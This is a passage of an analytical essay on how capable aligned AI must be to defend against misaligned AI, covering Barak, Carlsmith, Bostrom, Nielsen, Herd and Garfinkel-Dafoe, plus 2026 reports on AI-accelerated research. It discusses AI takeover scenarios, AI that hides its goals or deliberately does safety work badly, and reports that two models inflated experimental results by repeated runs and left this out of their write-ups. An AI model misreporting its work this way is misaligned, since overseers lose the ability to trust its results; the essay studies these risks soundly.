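### Relative and absolute power

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion without using game theory. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (January 2025), he argued that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others, not its absolute power. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With those weapons 200 years ago, it might have ruled the world, but today it is isolated and ranks 178th in income per person.

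Barak measured intelligence roughly by the computing power behind it, which people can use for attack, for defense or for neutral purposes such as making money. The world stays fairly orderly today because spending on defense, policing and safety far exceeds spending by criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI multiplies what each side can do with its resources. It may help attackers more, but Barak argued that the extra help is finite, so a large enough defensive effort can make up for it. If attackers get r times as much from each unit of computing power as defenders do, defenders need

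computing power used for defense > r × computing power used for attack

Barak gave several reasons to think r isn't enormous. In very large attacks, the resources required probably grow faster than the damage, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. He therefore expected damage to follow an S-shaped curve, on which the final step to extinction would be extremely hard. He also doubted that intelligence is what attackers most lack. He argued that better intelligence would often have helped the defenders more than the attackers before Pearl Harbor, September 11 and the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

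Barak's inequality counts only the computing power that people actually use for defense. If attackers have 1% of the total and others have 99%, but the others use nine-tenths of theirs for business, the defensive advantage is about 10 to 1, not 99 to 1. Barak's proposal accounts for this by having a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of computing power go to safety research, monitoring and other protections at all times.

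A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version replied that superintelligent AI might produce a century of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal technologies. Aligned AIs would have to find a defense against each one in time, and the commenter expected them to fail at least once. If defenders had an independent 95% chance of handling each of ten such technologies, they would handle all ten only about 60% of the time.

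Barak answered that this treated the attackers' advantage as infinite, which he saw no reason to believe. He claimed only that aligned AI could hold off misaligned AI if it dominated completely, with an advantage like that of the United States over North Korea rather than over Russia. The commenter accepted that the attackers' advantage was probably finite for most technologies but said a finite requirement can still be out of reach. Stopping an asteroid is possible in principle, but people in 1825 couldn't have done it with a few years' warning. That reply seems right to me, though it leaves open how many technologies would put defense out of reach in this way.

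Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pressed Barak on the size of r. Barak had suggested that 5,000 experts trying to foresee and prevent damage would have a good chance against 50 trying to cause as much as possible. Greenblatt thought the imbalance could be well over 100 to 1 for at least one biological threat, so 5,000 might not be enough. With an imbalance that large, Christiano's 99% majority would also lose, even if it put all its resources into defense. Barak's and Greenblatt's numbers are both guesses, and Barak said he didn't know enough biology to argue the case.

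They also disagreed about how much protection the S-shaped curve gives. Barak guessed that killing 99% of people might be ten times as hard as killing 90%, while Greenblatt guessed about twice as hard. Greenblatt added that an attacker might not need to kill everyone. If an AI with 0.1% of the world's resources destroyed 99.95% of everyone else's, it would have about twice the survivors' combined resources and could outgrow them.

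Another commenter agreed that the world would probably be fine if many projects reached superintelligence together and most of their AIs were aligned, but didn't expect either to happen. The commenter argued that alignment takes time and reduces performance, so the most powerful AI at any moment would tend to be misaligned. Barak thought companies would have commercial reasons to spend more on alignment, because AI has to be aligned to be useful. The commenter replied that an AI hiding its real goals would seem just as useful until it was too late. Barak is more guarded in a later essay, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), where he writes that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

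Many AI systems may also fail at alignment together, because a company can run millions of copies of one model, and any hidden flaw in that model is in every copy. Defenders who believed they held 99% of the world's computing power could find that much of it was running AI that worked against them. Different companies' models may have different flaws, which makes a total loss less likely, but how far defenders can rely on their majority still depends on how well they can check their AI.

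### A lower and an upper bound

Van Merwijk's symmetry thesis implies that defenders need AI at least roughly as capable as the attackers' AI. Strategy-stealing implies that they need about that much and no more, because defenders who can match every strategy and hold most of the resources gain nothing essential from smarter AI. If both claims are true and the strongest misaligned AI has a capability of 70 out of 100, defenders need about 70, and they need more whenever the attackers' AI improves.

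The lower bound fails if defenders have easier methods that attackers can't get around. Formal verification, the counterexample in *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, may be one such method. A large number of AIs with a capability of 50 might then be enough, especially if they had time to prepare.

The upper bound fails if copying the attacker doesn't protect anyone. If a criminal locks a hospital's files, the hospital can't get them back by locking the criminal's files. Strategy-stealing works best in a contest to accumulate resources, where each side can do what the other does, and less well when one side can destroy what the other needs to survive. Defenders facing that threat may need a much larger share of resources, a way to stop the attack before it starts, or AI well above 70 to invent a protection.

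The upper bound may also fail only temporarily. Greenblatt guessed that defense wouldn't be at a great disadvantage once technology reached its limits, though it might require extremely burdensome measures, such as having everyone live in sealed laboratories. He expected attackers to have their largest advantage in an intermediate period, when a dangerous technology exists but society hasn't yet adapted to it.

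## The view that AI near human expert level is enough if it is used in time

Greenblatt expects attackers to have their largest advantage before society has adapted to a new technology. If so, defenders gain most from work they finish early. Some researchers think that AI about as good as a top human expert could do enough of this work. It would find ways to keep the next generation of AI safe and strengthen the software, hospitals and institutions that later AI might attack. The next generation would then take over both jobs.

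On this view, the required capability stays near expert level even if much stronger AI arrives later, because each AI only has to align a successor slightly better than itself. But the first generation has to be trustworthy, since a hidden flaw in it could pass to every later one. It also has to finish its work before somebody builds AI that people can't control.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith set out this argument in the March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. Carlsmith uses the title phrase for any plan that relies mainly on future AI labor to deal with the alignment problem, without waiting for human researchers to make a radical breakthrough.

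Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps even more. In the safety loop, developers apply AI they can already use safely to safety work. If that succeeds, they can safely use stronger AI for more safety work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to help people restrain it.

Suppose developers can keep AI safe up to a capability of 60 out of 100, and the strongest AI is at 50. If AI helps raise capability by 3 points a month, while safety research done mostly by people raises the safe limit by only 1, AI passes the limit after five months. If AI helps safety research just as much, the limit also rises by 3 points a month and the gap stays at 10. Slowing capability growth to 1 point a month would also preserve the gap, but safety researchers would wait longer for better AI to help them.

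Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use of this labor and examines it in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. AI already grades other models' answers during training and checks their written reasoning for cheating. Later systems might propose ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results. Outside alignment research, AI could prove that code is secure, look for rogue AI systems, and help develop vaccines and cheap diagnostic tests. It could also forecast how dangerous a planned model will be, or help rival governments find an agreement that inspectors can verify. Carlsmith expects safety to come from many such improvements by many people rather than from a single pivotal act.

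How capable the AI must be may differ by job. For instance, helping governments coordinate might take less capable AI than alignment research does.

As Carlsmith understood their position in early 2024, MIRI's leaders instead thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment until it had found ways to make people smarter. Carlsmith replies that this gives up the most powerful available tool before anyone has seriously tried to use it. Enhancing people would also take a long time, so the plan probably needs a long worldwide halt, which Carlsmith doubts anyone can arrange.

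### How hardening widens the sweet spot

The best period for this work is Carlsmith's "sweet spot". It has a lower edge, where AI becomes very useful for safety, and an upper edge, where AI could overpower people despite their countermeasures. Roughly,

time in the sweet spot = (upper edge − lower edge) ÷ speed of AI progress

If AI becomes very useful at a capability of 45 points and could take over at 55, and capability rises by 2 points a month, people have five months to use it before it could take over.

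The upper edge depends on the world as well as on the AI. An AI with a capability of 60 might be able to overpower a society with insecure networks and slow vaccine production, but not a better-protected one. Strengthening these defenses therefore raises the upper edge, and AI can do much of that work.

The offense-defense balance determines how much time this adds. Suppose a large hardening program raises the upper edge by 15 points where defense is easy, but by only 3 where attack is easy. The five months become twelve and a half in the first case and six and a half in the second. The scale is invented, but the example shows why two people who agree about how hard alignment is can disagree about whether expert-level AI will have time to solve it.

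Hardening also protects people from developers who ignore safety research. A company's new alignment method doesn't help if a rival doesn't use it, but secure software makes a hospital safer no matter who built the AI that attacks it. However, Carlsmith notes that some proposals for deterring reckless AI projects rely on countries being able to sabotage one another's computers, which better security would make harder.

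The sweet spot may not exist. AI might be able to overpower humanity before it can help much with safety, and this is more likely where attack is easy, because a fairly modest AI could then do enormous harm. AI might also pass through the sweet spot too quickly for anyone to benefit. Or people might fail to get good safety work from AI that is able to do it, either because they can't tell good work from bad or because the AI deliberately does safety work badly while doing other tasks well. Carlsmith considers these worries serious and doesn't claim to have answered them in this essay.

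Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could take power and people rely on its motivations to keep it from doing so. Safety work can continue there, but only if alignment has improved enough by then. Carlsmith therefore suggests that if people can pause AI development only briefly, they may do best to pause inside the sweet spot, when each month yields the most AI safety work.

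### Eight years of work in two months

MIRI's *The Problem* gives reasons to think that AI would stay near human level only briefly, and that this period would be of little use. In Go, for example, AI went from losing to every professional player to beating all of them in about a year. MIRI also repeats Yudkowsky's argument that practice on weaker systems may not prepare developers for dangerous ones.

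In the comments, one reader estimated how much safety work a company could still do. In this scenario, the company's AIs are only a little better than top human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other work done on a computer, and they are almost perfectly aligned with what the company wants. The company devotes 20% of its resources to making future models safe and 80% to making them more capable.

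The commenter guessed that such a company would have about 3 million AI labor-years per year, meaning that its AIs would do as much work in a year as 3 million experts. Each running copy of the AI would work about 50 times as fast as a person. The arithmetic is then:

3,000,000 ÷ 50 = 60,000 copies running at once

20% of 60,000 = 12,000 copies working on safety

2 months × 50 = 100 months, or about 8 years of work per copy

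Rounding 12,000 down to 10,000 gives the commenter's result that in two months the AIs would do as much work as 10,000 top experts do in about eight years. In six months they would do 25 years of that work. If they then improved until they were as productive as copies running five times faster, another two months would add about 40 years.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that the Apollo program and the rocket research leading up to it took roughly 3.5 million person-years over 69 years. Two months of the AIs' safety work comes to about 100,000 person-years, or 3% of that. The essay also considers P versus NP, which Stephen Cook framed 55 years ago and which is still unsolved. The labor estimate is more reassuring if alignment resembles building a rocket, where work adds up fairly steadily, than if it resembles a problem that can remain unsolved after decades of effort.

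The estimate also depends on the company having those months. The commenter thought things would probably go well unless AI progress was very fast or alignment was very difficult, and accepted that the plan could fail if alignment research needed a lot of computing power. The AIs would have little computing power per year of work, so they could do much more theory than large experiments. If the 20% were 2%, two months would yield about 10,000 person-years instead of 100,000.

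But this view depends most on the assumption that the AIs are already aligned, even on open-ended tasks where people can't easily check the results. The commenter put the chance at about 40% that AI at this level would scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers, if nobody actively tried to prevent it. The commenter would also be skeptical of any estimate below 3% for the risk of the whole approach.

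### The case against the estimate

A more pessimistic commenter denied that safety has a feedback loop comparable to the one for capability. The commenter saw no reason to think that AI helps safety research as much as capability research, or that safety requires less work. Companies also have strong incentives to use AI for capability research, which the commenter thought would be extremely hard to change. The commenter therefore expected each advance to leave safety further behind, and thought a halt was by far the most likely way for it to catch up.

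Part of this objection does not undermine the labor estimate, which already gives capability research four times as much labor as safety research. The estimate requires only that enough total safety work be done before the next dangerous step, so a weak safety loop could still succeed if the remaining problem were small or progress were slow. The relative speed of the two loops matters much more if each generation of AI requires more safety work than the last.

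The pessimist's other objection was that an argument about solving alignment shouldn't start by assuming the AIs are aligned. Some methods may work on current models, others on AI that does research by itself, and others on superintelligence. The pessimist thought it a mistake to assume that methods for current models would also work on research AIs. An AI that can do open-ended conceptual work may already be capable enough to raise the usual worries about superintelligence.

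The optimist accepted that they disagreed about this earlier step, and thought it significant that so much of the problem might reduce to aligning AI of roughly human ability. Researchers can test such AI directly, make mistakes and try again if it doesn't scheme, but its good behavior in tests may mean very little if it does. The optimist thinks the ceiling for existing methods and their near descendants may well reach expert level, while the pessimist thinks it may not reach even that.

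### How much research AI did in 2026

The capability loop was already at least partly running by late 2026. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

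*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

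Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capability and safety. That check would have shown whether an actual company spends close to the 20% in the labor estimate.

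Doubling the speed halves the time in the sweet spot, so the five months in the example above become two and a half. It may also be hard to tell when that time has begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

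Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. If better methods had supplied 60% of earlier progress and training compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed.

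Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor, so making methods improve 2.7 times as fast takes about seven times the labor. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase in total, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

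Other researchers had expected much less. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as giving every employee four hours for each hour worked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Plans that count on several months with expert-level AI need a more accurate forecast than Greenblatt's.

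AI's share of the credit is in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting this extra power separately reduces AI's share from METR's 80% to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

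Progress is about 3.5 times as fast with ten times the labor and the same computing power, and ten times as fast with ten times as much of both. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes instead that labor has grown faster than before but computing power hasn't. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because so much of the evidence is redacted.

By the same formula, a hundred times as much labor with no additional computing power would make alignment research only about 13 times as fast, if it depends on experiments to the same degree. For the safety loop to keep up, companies would have to give it chips as well as AI workers.

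Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power may slow the acceleration before it compounds into superintelligence. Even in that case, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that society could handle that.

AI looks less capable in tests of whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe an attempt to have AI discover a new training method by itself. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, with no internet access. They compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

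Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15%. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still didn't match it. This was one task, and Owen and Bye call the results early. They also note that the models did far better than those from a year earlier.

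Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, although their reasoning showed they knew this would have that effect. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, so it isn't evidence that AI sabotages safety work in particular. It does support Carlsmith's worry about checking, because the researchers caught the problem on a task with a numerical score, which much alignment research lacks.

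The results from METR and Epoch AI are compatible, because AI can greatly speed up researchers who choose the problems and check the answers even if it cannot replace them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. The AIs in the labor estimate are considerably more capable than these models, since they outperform top experts and do careful work that nobody can easily check.

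Until AI reaches that point, human checking limits how much safety work can be relied on. Suppose AI produces 10,000 alignment results a month and a person needs a day to verify each one. A team of 100 people working 20 days a month can verify 2,000 of them. Doubling the number of AIs doing research would not raise that number, but a reliable way to check a result in half a day would double it.

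## The view that aligned AI of any strength may not be enough

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith disagree about how capable aligned AI has to be, but each thinks some level would be enough if developers could reach it safely. Other researchers doubt this. If someone discovered a cheap way to kill millions of people and nobody could build a defense against it, a highly capable aligned AI might understand the attack perfectly and still fail to prevent it, because that would mean finding everyone who was preparing one and stopping them in time. Success would depend on the AI's capability, what the police are allowed to monitor, and which rules governments agree on.

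### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do some harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back after drawing it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

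Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons, which few states have because the materials are hard to make. He imagines that a bomb had turned out to need only glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have confiscated all the glass, and they couldn't have kept the method secret, because other physicists would have rediscovered it. Hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city, though no single person could have destroyed civilization.

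Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

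The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. Governments can't watch people closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many pursue money, status or comfort, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great personal sacrifice.

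If the hypothesis is true, perhaps no AI could provide enough protection while the world stays in this condition, in which case raising the safe capability ceiling wouldn't help. But this conclusion also requires that no affordable protection exists, or that it would come too late. Bostrom allows that inventing such a protection can end a period of vulnerability, and a capable aligned AI might be the inventor. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

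### Four kinds of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Reducing their number would help little. Suppose 10,000 people would use a destructive technology, and the number needed to devastate civilization is somewhere between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group to 5,000 helps only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has about a 7.5% chance. Bostrom estimates that halving the group would reduce Type-1 risk by 5 or 10%.

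A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors a reason to do enormous harm. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because their submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation. Jervis saw this as the danger in a crisis. Bostrom also mentions a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks.

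In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do a little harm. Bostrom imagines climate change several times worse than it is, in which each polluter still gains by polluting. A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that nobody foresees. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954, the bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one ingredient would behave.

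Aligned AI looks most useful against accidents, since it might find an error before a test is run. It is less obviously useful when people benefit from the harm they cause, because an AI that does what its owner wants will serve those interests too.

### Leaving the default condition

Bostrom doubts that the world could stop all technological development or change people's motives enough, which leaves two general remedies. One is policing that can stop almost anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. The other is some form of global governance that can make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to. Some threats require both, since a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone.

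Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far such policing might go. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He doesn't conclude that anyone should build it, and he warns that it could help despots suppress rebellion and that a world government in the wrong hands might never let people try an alternative.

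The AI in this system might not have to be very capable, because noticing that someone is preparing an attack can be much easier than inventing a defense against it. But the political requirements are extreme. In the trade-off that Critch's commenter described, this system puts nearly all the burden on politics.

Bostrom also doubts that governments would act in time if they waited for a clear warning. People recognized the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a newly published discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would make tyranny easier.

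### How alignment work could bring the danger closer

Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) applies the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He worries most about "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap, easy to make and able to end humanity. This is a more extreme idea than Bostrom's, which also covers technologies that only a rich state could afford.

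Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature can always serve both good and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how people could have had one without the other. ASI would speed up both helpful and harmful discoveries. The basic danger is therefore the power ASI provides, whether people or a rogue AI use it. Nielsen thinks talking mainly about rogue AI has led many people who find that scenario implausible to dismiss the whole risk.

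He doesn't expect alignment to contain this power for long. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and some open-source developers will want AI with fewer restrictions, and they can adapt the methods that companies use to build safer products. Restrictions also keep shifting because people disagree about which knowledge is too dangerous to share, whereas any developer can pursue the fixed goal of making AI understand the world as well as possible.

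Nielsen's most controversial claim is that much alignment work makes things worse. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Christiano helped develop it for alignment, and it later made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular. That success helped start a race to build ASI. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies already have commercial reasons to pay for it.

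The example shows that alignment research can help sell AI, but Nielsen doesn't estimate how much earlier the race started because of the method. Better-behaved models may have justified starting it a few months early, but a ten-year difference would have left governments with far less time to prepare.

### The supply of safety

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares aligning an AI system to making matches safe. Societies control fire with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades rather than by redesigning matches. A single person can start a fire for nothing. In his earlier essay, Nielsen cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it, or about five dollars of protection for every dollar of loss.

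Markets supply safety well when harm is quick and visible and falls on customers. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets do worse when harm appears decades later, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with polluted rivers. Nielsen expects the dangers of ASI to resemble those of asbestos and pollution, because they may stay hidden in models for a long time and no single company will be clearly to blame.

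Nielsen now thinks it is more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it would have taken a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He believes that bioengineering has since put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups. That claim depends on the evidence from biology. Better institutions can make the world less vulnerable even as technology advances.

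Nielsen therefore restates the alignment problem as the question of how a civilization can keep supplying enough safety to flourish while preserving humane values. New technologies keep reopening this problem, so no solution is permanent. He admits he has no full program, but he is interested in forms of surveillance that limit the watchers by design, such as cryptographic methods for nuclear inspections. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) also raises the idea of an "AI danger tax", like a carbon tax, to make companies bear more of the cost of the risks they create.

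### Obedient AI with many owners

Nielsen is mainly concerned with what people will discover using powerful AI, while Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, is more concerned with what its owners will do to one another. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and because obedience seems easier to build than good values. If nobody stops other projects, more and more people will own an AGI that can improve itself. Eventually one owner may order their AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over.

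Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. The players get only one round, so nobody can punish a betrayal later. Adding players makes betrayal more likely. If each owner has an independent 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 9% with nine owners and 63% with a hundred. Herd thinks a handful of governments with AGI could coexist for a while, but not if teenagers and "malcontents" had it too.

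One commenter saw a contradiction between Herd's claims that a pivotal act would be difficult and that the first to attack would probably win. An attack that defeats every rival and stops new ones from appearing is itself a pivotal act. If such an attack is feasible, a well-meaning owner could carry it out first, and if it isn't, an aggressor can't win that way either.

Herd gave two replies. The first is that an act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so decent people may put it off until it would be even bloodier. The second is that the worst owner may act first, because someone who wants to rule the world will be less troubled by the risk of mass death.

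These replies save the argument by changing the reason the well-meaning owners lose. Their AI is strong enough to stop the others, but they hesitate to act. More capable AI would then help only if it found a less violent method or persuaded its owners to act.

After the discussion, Herd changed part of the forecast and thought the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spread, even at some risk. Herd hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of AGI to win support, and use their own AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Aligned AI might be enough in that case, but only because a few powerful people had agreed to stop everyone else.

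*The Polarity Problem* is more favorable to a world with several superintelligences, suggesting that it is likely to be safer than a world with only one because humans are less likely to lose all their power. Its models of which world will emerge depend on how long an attack takes to develop, how long a defense takes, and how much later the defender starts. If an attack takes ten months, a defense takes six and the defender starts three months late, the defense is ready a month before the attack. Herd's scenario is most dangerous when the attacker stays hidden, since the defender may then start much later.

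### Who benefits from rapid growth

Another of Herd's commenters doubted that enough technologies favor attackers. The commenter thought biotechnology came closest and saw no reason to think the first to strike would win in every other domain. The commenter also argued that AI would let both sides expand their resources, so an attacker who started with far less would stay behind.

Herd answered that the two sides might not start expanding at the same time. Suppose the attacker has 1 unit of resources, the defenders have 99, and anyone willing to build self-copying factories can double their resources every month. If everyone builds them, the ratio stays at 99 to 1. If only the attacker does, after seven months it has 128 units to the defenders' 99. Herd expects more responsible owners to be slower to turn the Earth or the Moon over to military production.

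The defenders can avoid this if they notice the growth early enough and respond. Herd also argued that physics favors attack, because releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something that can withstand it, but conceded that the overall balance is unknown.

### How rare black balls are

The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", is that even in the semi-anarchic default condition, humanity is extremely unlikely to gain abilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable. He thinks many disputes about existential risk come down to which of the two hypotheses people find plausible. Barak, for example, rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis.

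To illustrate how a danger could go unnoticed, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium. Its inhabitants would probably never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But once they understood enough chemistry, they might learn to start one that burned across the planet. The example shows that a recipe for ruin is physically possible and could stay hidden for a long time, but it is not evidence that Earth has one.

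Black balls seem to have been rare among the inventions people have made so far, but that is less reassuring for a period in which AI greatly speeds up invention and reaches unexplored areas of science. Nielsen adds that people will never invent most possible technologies, so the choice of what to research matters. Bostrom likewise favors developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against, but he warns that if destruction still has the advantage once technology is fully mature, this only delays the danger.

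### Whether governments would respond

Some of Herd's critics expected society to react strongly long before AGI is widespread, as people lose jobs and AI disrupts public life. Herd agreed that the public would pay attention but expected people to make poor decisions. Another commenter suggested that AI advisers would warn every owner that fighting would end in disaster. Such warnings would help only if there were a cooperative arrangement that each owner preferred to attacking, and Herd wasn't sure one existed.

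One proposal was to build AI chips that stop working without regular certificates issued under an international treaty. A country that seized such chips couldn't use them for long. Herd doubted that the chips would withstand tampering by a state's engineers, and thought the world probably already had enough ordinary chips to build AGI once algorithms improved.

Nielsen grants that people have dealt with the early problems of thousands of inventions as they arose. He also imagines telling someone in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. That person would probably have predicted ruin, but societies developed the rule of law and democracy instead. But those institutions took thousands of years to develop, and ASI may leave far less time.

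### Whether alignment is still necessary

Byrnes responded to Nielsen's first essay by pointing out that if a single AI ends up in control of the world, its alignment determines what happens to everyone. Nielsen replied that he had never called alignment unnecessary. He considers it one part of making ASI safe, but he expects companies to pay for it anyway, so he advises people to work on governance and defenses instead. He also suspects that alignment work has made a single dominant AI less likely to arrive, but likely to arrive sooner if it does.

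Nielsen's own account of markets, however, implies that companies may neglect the most important part of alignment. Customers quickly notice when a chatbot is rude or ignores instructions, so companies fix those problems. But as Barak's critic pointed out, an AI that hid its goals would please customers as well as an honest one, and most of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. Research on detecting such an AI may therefore need support from outside the market as much as governance does.

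## Does growing capability help attackers or defenders?

The four views first disagree about what happens when attackers and defenders both get better AI. If better AI mostly helps attackers, defenders need a growing lead to stay safe, but if it mostly helps defenders, they can manage with AI no better than the attackers'. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that it can help attackers first and defenders later.

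Garfinkel and Dafoe examine whether the balance between attack and defense shifts as both sides spend more. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, then raise A and D in a fixed ratio and look at how success changes.

### Gaps in a front line

In their model of an invasion, an army attacks a border that it could cross at several points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops at a few points. To break through at a point, the attacker must outnumber the defenders there by some ratio. Neither side can fit more than a certain number of troops at one point.

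force that breaks through at a point = attackers there − (required ratio × defenders there)

In their example, the two armies are always the same size, the border has ten points, the required ratio is 2 to 1, and each army can place at most one unit of troops at a point. If each army has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through, and with four, 0.8 do. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker can send only one unit to any of them, and nobody gets through.

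Garfinkel and Dafoe see a similar pattern in the fall of France in 1940. The Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, didn't cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap. They think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

### A hundred software flaws

Software has gaps too, and an attacker benefits from a flaw that it has found and the defender hasn't. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides search independently, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left. They also assume that the attacker can't use a flaw once the defender has found it.

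If a program has N flaws and each side finds each one with probability p, then on average

flaws that only the attacker knows = N × p × (1 − p)

The attacker has to find the flaw (probability p) and the defender has to miss it (probability 1 − p). The table is for a program with 100 flaws, and its last column gives the share of them a defender would have to find to leave the attacker with one flaw on average.

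| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, if the defender is equally good | Share the defender must find to leave one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 25 | 98% |
| 90% | 9 | 98.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | 99% |

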